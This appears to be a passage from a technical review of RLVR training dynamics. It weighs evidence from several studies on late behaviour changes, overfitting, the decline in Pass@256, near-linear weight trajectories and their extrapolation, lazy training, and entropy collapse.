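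The weight decay comparison proves very little. At the settings used, a run of 2,000 steps covers only 0.016% of the weight decay timescale, so removing weight decay could hardly have made a difference. Even a test in which weight decay could matter would not have ruled out grokking, because Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without it.

The entropy bonus is much more informative. Without it, the model improved little after step 150, about when it mastered the training problem. Adding the bonus raised the average score by 2.3 points, and a higher sampling temperature added another 0.8. Most of the late improvement therefore seems to depend on an explicit part of the objective that keeps acting after the reward levels off. Improvement of that kind is not a change of *implicit* bias under the definition used for late switches.

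The bonus also maintains the training signal by making the model try unusual answers, some of which are wrong. A single wrong answer in a group has a large negative advantage, and the batch is big enough to include such errors. If each copy of the problem forms its own group, about ten of the 128 groups contain both right and wrong answers at 99% success, and about one does at 99.9%. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured the policy gradient and found that it was still nonzero after step 100.

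They suggest that the entropy bonus then pushes the model to try new ways of solving the problem, while the policy gradient uses the reward to suppress those that fail. This would explain why the two work well together, but they leave a rigorous test to future work.

After about 1,400 steps of training on the sail problem, the model's answers to it began to mix correct calculations with meaningless text in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate. The reward cannot prevent such a change because it depends only on the final answer. The change would not show up in the scores, so anyone looking for late changes in RLVR also has to read the answers.

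A better test for a late switch would omit the entropy bonus, fix the sampling temperature, and train for thousands of steps with several random seeds. It would also need some way to maintain the training signal, such as very large groups. If test accuracy still rose long after the training problem was solved, implicit bias would be a much better explanation.

### Twenty passes over a larger set

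With more training problems, the pattern reverses, and training accuracy keeps rising after test accuracy levels off. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the training part of MATH, the dataset MATH500 is drawn from, sampling eight answers per problem. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed at around 72%. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on their 1,209 problems, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, although test scores had not improved much since step 1,000.

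This looks like ordinary overfitting, so the run gives no evidence of a late switch. It doesn't rule out a switch later in training either, because the model had not solved all its training problems by the end.

The set of problems a model can solve may change even when its average accuracy stays flat. On two harder benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy barely changed between epochs 5 and 20 (37.3% to 37.7%), but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

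Problems that the model rarely solves have a large effect on this measure. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its success rate falls to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%, while its single-attempt accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overtraining. During the run, the share of training problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Further training on these problems can raise their success rate only slightly, but it keeps concentrating probability on the answers the model already prefers, as in the example with two correct solutions.

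They also tested this explanation by training only on problems where all eight samples were wrong. GRPO cannot learn from such groups, so the experiment required an algorithm that penalizes wrong answers directly. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 then rose above that of the untrained model. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. This is strong evidence that the choice of problems causes the loss of variety, and no late change of bias is needed to explain it.

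The loss could still resemble misgrokking if researchers measured only Pass@256. Plotting Pass@256 from the first epoch would help distinguish a gradual decline from a late one.

### Straight paths through weight space

If a run switched to a new solution, we would expect its weights to change direction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found little sign of this. They fitted a straight line to the value of each weight over time and calculated $R^2$, the share of its variation that the line explains. They did the same for the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of reasoning texts.

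The 13 settings are 12 reinforcement learning runs and one supervised fine-tuning run for comparison. The reinforcement learning runs cover three algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The median $R^2$ for these runs was between 0.73 and 0.87 for the weights and between 0.73 and 0.84 for the log-probabilities. For supervised fine-tuning, the median was 0.43 for the weights and 0.34 for the log-probabilities.

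A random walk with no trend has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44 against time, so the supervised run was hardly straighter than chance. The higher values in RLVR indicate a real trend, but they do not show that the weights moved at a constant speed. A weight that grew like $\log t$, as in the margin theorems, would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.93 over a tenfold increase in training time.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also confounded, because the supervised run used a different model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times as high as in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

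Wang, Liu and colleagues rejected three explanations for the straight paths:

- Small weight changes are not enough to explain them, since weights that changed by more than 5% also had an average $R^2$ above 0.7. The paths stayed straight when the learning rate was ten times as high, although performance suffered.
- AdamW's averaging of past gradients is not the cause either. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the median $R^2$ for the weights was 0.81.
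- Earlier supervised fine-tuning is not necessary, because the paths were also straight when they started from a base model.

They propose that noise is a main cause. The reward applies to a whole answer, so a good step in a failed answer is penalized as much as the mistake that ruined it. Over many updates these errors average out, and only the most common patterns leave a consistent trend. To test this, they randomly reversed the training signal for some tokens in supervised fine-tuning. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58 but fell again when the noise became too strong.

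This is evidence that noise contributes to the difference, but much of the difference remains unexplained, since even the noisy supervised run was less straight than any of the reinforcement learning runs. The experiment also weakened the training signal, because reversing a quarter of the tokens halves the average gradient. This could slow training and so shorten the path, and a shorter piece of any smooth path looks straighter.

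### Predicting later checkpoints

Extrapolation is a more demanding test than fitting a line after training. Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the line from the weights at step 0 through those at step 300. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved up to about step 900 on this line, then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance.

They also alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated ones. After 180 real steps, the model exceeded 38% on AIME 2024, a level that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach. The short bursts of training were therefore enough to find the directions needed for most of the improvement in that part of the run.

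This makes a switch within the extrapolated stretch less likely but does not exclude one. Two models with the same score can have different weights, and the repeated bursts of real training let the weights change direction. A more direct test would compare the extrapolated weights at step 900 with the real ones. If they agreed at first and then separated sharply, the step where they separated would be the place to look for a switch.

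### Does a straight path mean lazy training?

Lazy training can produce straight paths because the features stay fixed. If the reward also keeps favouring the same kinds of answers, successive updates point in similar directions. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified version of GRPO. They show that the gradient stays close to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times the average log-probability gradient of correct answers at the start of training, where $p$ is the success rate.

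But their proof assumes lazy training, so it cannot show that real runs are lazy. It is also least informative near the end of training, when a late switch would occur. The multiplier stays between 0.5 and 2 for success rates from 20% to 80% but is about 10 at 99%, whereas the true gradient in the one-logit model approaches zero. The results differ because the log-probability gradient of a correct answer shrinks as that answer becomes certain, and the proof assumes that this gradient hardly changes.

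A straight path can also occur without lazy training. The one-weight model used earlier to explain laziness can only move along a straight line, even when its only feature changes a lot. Conversely, a lazy network's path can bend, because the network learns some examples faster than others and the gradient changes direction as the network finishes learning each one.

The group also made measurements that come closer to testing for lazy training. In a representative layer, they split the change in the output into a part that is linear in the changes to the weights and inputs and a part that comes from the product of those changes. The linear part was much larger, as lazy training predicts, but confirming lazy training would require measuring the linearization error of the whole model and the kernel at several checkpoints.

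### Small and sparse changes

Wang, Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found other regularities in RLVR updates. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that the changes were largely confined to about 20% of the weights. Zhu and colleagues described updates that avoid the principal directions. Cai Yuchen and colleagues found in 2026 that a single direction in each weight update accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

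Such restricted changes make it plausible that RLVR mostly adjusts features from pretraining, but training might still not be lazy, because a small change to a few important weights could alter the features considerably. Some of the apparent sparsity could also come from rounding. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so many small updates would not appear in a checkpoint saved in that format.

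The signal also seems to be sparse across tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses models trained with three algorithms and finds that only a small fraction of token positions carry useful signal. An average over all tokens could miss a late change at the few positions that determine the model's approach, so researchers looking for a switch should measure the kernel and the margins at those positions separately.

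### Late collapse

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the weights stopped following a straight line near entropy collapse, the point at which the model becomes so certain of its next tokens that its answers lose their variety. They could not tell whether the collapse or the change in direction came first. Growing logits may cause the collapse and then make the weights change direction, or the change in direction may be an early sign of the collapse.

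If training had been lazy until then, this could be a harmful late departure from the lazy regime. But the learning rate is another possible cause. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every update points in a helpful direction, yet the success rate falls to zero because the steps are too large. The largest safe step depends on the gradient gap, so a learning rate that works early in a run could be too high later.

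Restarting from a checkpoint shortly before the collapse, with the same prompts and a lower learning rate, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then remained stable after its weights had moved the same total distance as in the original run, the step size probably caused the collapse. If it still collapsed, and the kernel changed first on prompts that the model had already mastered, a late switch would be a serious possibility.
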